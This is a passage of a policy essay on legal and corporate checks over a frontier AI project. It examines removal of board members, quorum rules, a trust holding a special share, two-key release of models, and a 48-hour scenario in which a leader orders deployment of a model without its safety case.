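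The corporate form may still protect officials below the board. The D.C. Circuit case *Aviel v. Gor* (2025) arose after Trump removed the whole board of the Inter-American Foundation, a government corporation that makes development grants. He then named an official, Pete Marocco, as an acting board member, and both men tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sara Aviel. Two of the three judges thought both dismissals were probably invalid, because only the board could dismiss her and Marocco had probably not joined it lawfully. The third judge thought Trump could dismiss Aviel himself, but she also doubted that he could appoint Marocco without the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter*, decided a year later, raises the question of whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint.

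The judges' doubts about Marocco suggest a stronger design, in which the project cannot legally proceed without the board's vote. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shows how this could work. *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* (Camacho, 2025) reports that Trump's dismissal of two directors left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act, and stalled major decisions. The Nashville Scene reported that the TVA's bylaws bar a board without a quorum from starting new programmes or changing direction. If the law required four votes from a five-member board before anyone used a new model, a president who dismissed the whole board would still lack permission to use it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies.

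A board that controls AI training seems to have a weak claim to the Federal Reserve's exception from at-will removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts might look for founding-era institutions that justify protecting other officials. The Federal Reserve has the First and Second Banks of the United States as precedents, but an AI board has no obvious equivalent.

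### A chartered company

*Slaughter* does not apply to a company that stays private. But if the government created the company and chose most of its directors, courts might treat it as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railway Amtrak in 2015.

The charter could create a special share whose holder can veto listed decisions, such as putting a new frontier model into internal use. The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly determine who sits on the board, but the holder of this one could block a decision directly. Its effect on the balance of power would depend on who holds it. In June 2025, the US government took a special share in U.S. Steel that lets the President block steps such as moving the company's headquarters. A similar share in an AGI company would restrain the chief executive but give the President more power.

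A trust could hold the share instead. Its trustees would need long terms, their own staff, and funding that the company could not withdraw. The trust's founding document should also name someone, such as a state attorney general, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties.

Split approvals require two parties to agree before an action goes ahead. For example, a model's files could stay encrypted until the chief executive's deputy and a safety officer each enter a key. Only the trustees could dismiss the safety officer. Forethought suggests contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous projects. It considers these contracts promising because they are fairly easy to introduce, and it prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation.

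Forethought's note on world government gives reasons to prefer a government project, since companies' governance structures are neither designed for political power nor tested on it. The note proposes that several democratic countries share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also predicts that a government would intervene in a private project anyway, and would do so hastily. The company's charter might then stop mattering just when the project became most powerful.

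### An order with a 48-hour deadline

In this scenario, a project's head orders staff to put a new model into internal use within 48 hours, without its safety case. In the government project, the head is the President. Congress has created the board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes and required four of its five votes. Her account of staff pauses mainly covers training, so the scenario assumes that the rules extend them to internal use. The times in the table are guesses.

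| Hours | Who learns | Who may object, and what happens | What the President can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The project's director and the engineers installing the model | An engineer pauses the installation | Have her reassigned and give the job to someone else |
| 1–8 | The compliance and risk-monitoring teams, then the board | The board refuses to vote without a safety case, so using the model would be illegal | Put pressure on the members, then dismiss them |
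| 8–24 | Congress, if the law requires automatic notice | The empty board cannot approve anything, and Congress can threaten hearings or funding cuts | Name acting members and declare an emergency |
| 24–48 | A court, if someone sues | A judge can order a temporary halt | Appeal, or tell staff to proceed before the judge rules |

The design is most likely to fail at the third row. The Justice Department's *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation* (2025) says that the President's duty to carry out the laws lets him name acting members himself. Judges have been sceptical. In *RDI v. Marocco* (2026), a judge recounted his own earlier finding that the President probably could not appoint Marocco to the board of a similar foundation for Africa. But in Aviel's case, the D.C. Circuit judges left open whether a president may temporarily fill a vacant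 office in an emergency, because the government had not claimed one. A president racing a foreign rival would probably claim an emergency. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in advance that no acting member may approve a model.

Courts may also be too slow. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor*, Aviel learned of her dismissal on February 26, 2025, and sued on March 17. She won an order protecting her job on April 4, 37 days after the dismissal. The first hearing came two days after she sued, so a board member who had prepared court papers in advance might get a hearing before the deadline. But by the time Aviel sued, Marocco had ended almost all the foundation's contracts. A judge could order staff to switch a model off, but might not be able to undo what the model had already done to the project's code.

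The engineers could still refuse to install an unapproved model. A law making it a crime to install one would give them a personal reason to refuse, although the President could promise to pardon them.

In the company design, the chief executive heads the project. The trustees hold a special share that lets them veto internal use of the model, and using the model requires two keys.

| Hours | Who learns | Who may object, and what happens | What the chief executive can do next |
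|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The engineers installing the model | An engineer pauses the work and alerts the safety officer | Dismiss her and give the job to someone else |
| 1–8 | The safety officer, whose key the model needs | She refuses, and the files stay locked | Ask the trustees to replace her, or call the plan a test that needs no approval |
| 8–24 | The trustees and directors | The trustees refuse consent, and the directors can order him to stop or dismiss him | Threaten to leave with his staff, or ask the government for help |
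| 24–48 | A court, if the trustees sue | A judge can enforce the charter | Have loyal engineers break the lock |

Unlike the dismissed board members in the government project, the safety officer still has her job after 48 hours. The chief executive might try to change the charter first. Delaware law generally lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting, so founders with enough votes could approve an amendment within a day of the board proposing it. The special share therefore needs its own veto over charter amendments.

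The lock's security depends on who runs it. If the chief executive's engineers built it, they may be able to remove it, so it would be better for an outside computing supplier to hold the key. The definition of internal use also matters, because having the model write the company's code is internal use even if the company calls it a test.

The chief executive could also go to the President. If the government took over the company to get the model running, the trustees' veto might no longer apply, and the dispute would move to the executive branch.

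### What the checks would cost

The most obvious objection is that a competitor will not wait. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science of testing and controlling AI improves, and thinks the project should prepare for that delay. She replies that a single national project at least has no domestic rivals to race, and that governments can misjudge foreign ones. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. She would therefore put intelligence about rivals in a separate office, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. She would also fund ways to verify an international agreement to slow down. These replies are weakest if a less careful rival really is close and refuses to negotiate.

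A supermajority can also produce deadlock. Suppose each of five members independently approves a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. The chances of approval are then:

| Voting rule | Dangerous model, one checkpoint | Safe model, one checkpoint | Safe model, all four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five votes | 5.8% | 99% | 97% |
| Four of five votes | 0.7% | 92% | 71% |
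| Four votes needed, one seat vacant | 0.2% | 66% | 19% |

The four-vote rule stops most of the dangerous models that a simple majority would let through, but one vacancy makes it very hard for a safe model to pass every checkpoint on the first attempt. Hastings-Woodhouse would use simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions, such as approving a new test. Deadlock does less harm when it leaves the project with an older, safer model, unless the project urgently needs the new one, for example to fix a security flaw.

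A spy, or an employee who opposes the whole project, could pause work to sabotage it and claim to be cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would quickly review. She thinks letting staff pause work immediately is more cautious, because an AI system might conceivably become uncontrollable within hours, though she calls this speculative. To limit sabotage, a pause longer than an hour would need senior approval. With one needless pause a week, the project would lose about 0.6% of its time if managers ended each pause after an hour, and 43% if each lasted three days.

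Emergency overrides may be harder to contain. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the President could order a halt alone but would need the board's approval to proceed. A president would probably also want the power to proceed without the board in an emergency, and in a race almost any week can look like an emergency. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress could make each override expire after 72 hours, require that it be reported automatically, and forbid another without the board's vote, but the model would still have been in use for three days.

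Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no leader can remove all of them alone, and that some will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This is a reasonable answer about ambitious leaders, but it does not address an honest leader who believes that each new emergency justifies an exception.
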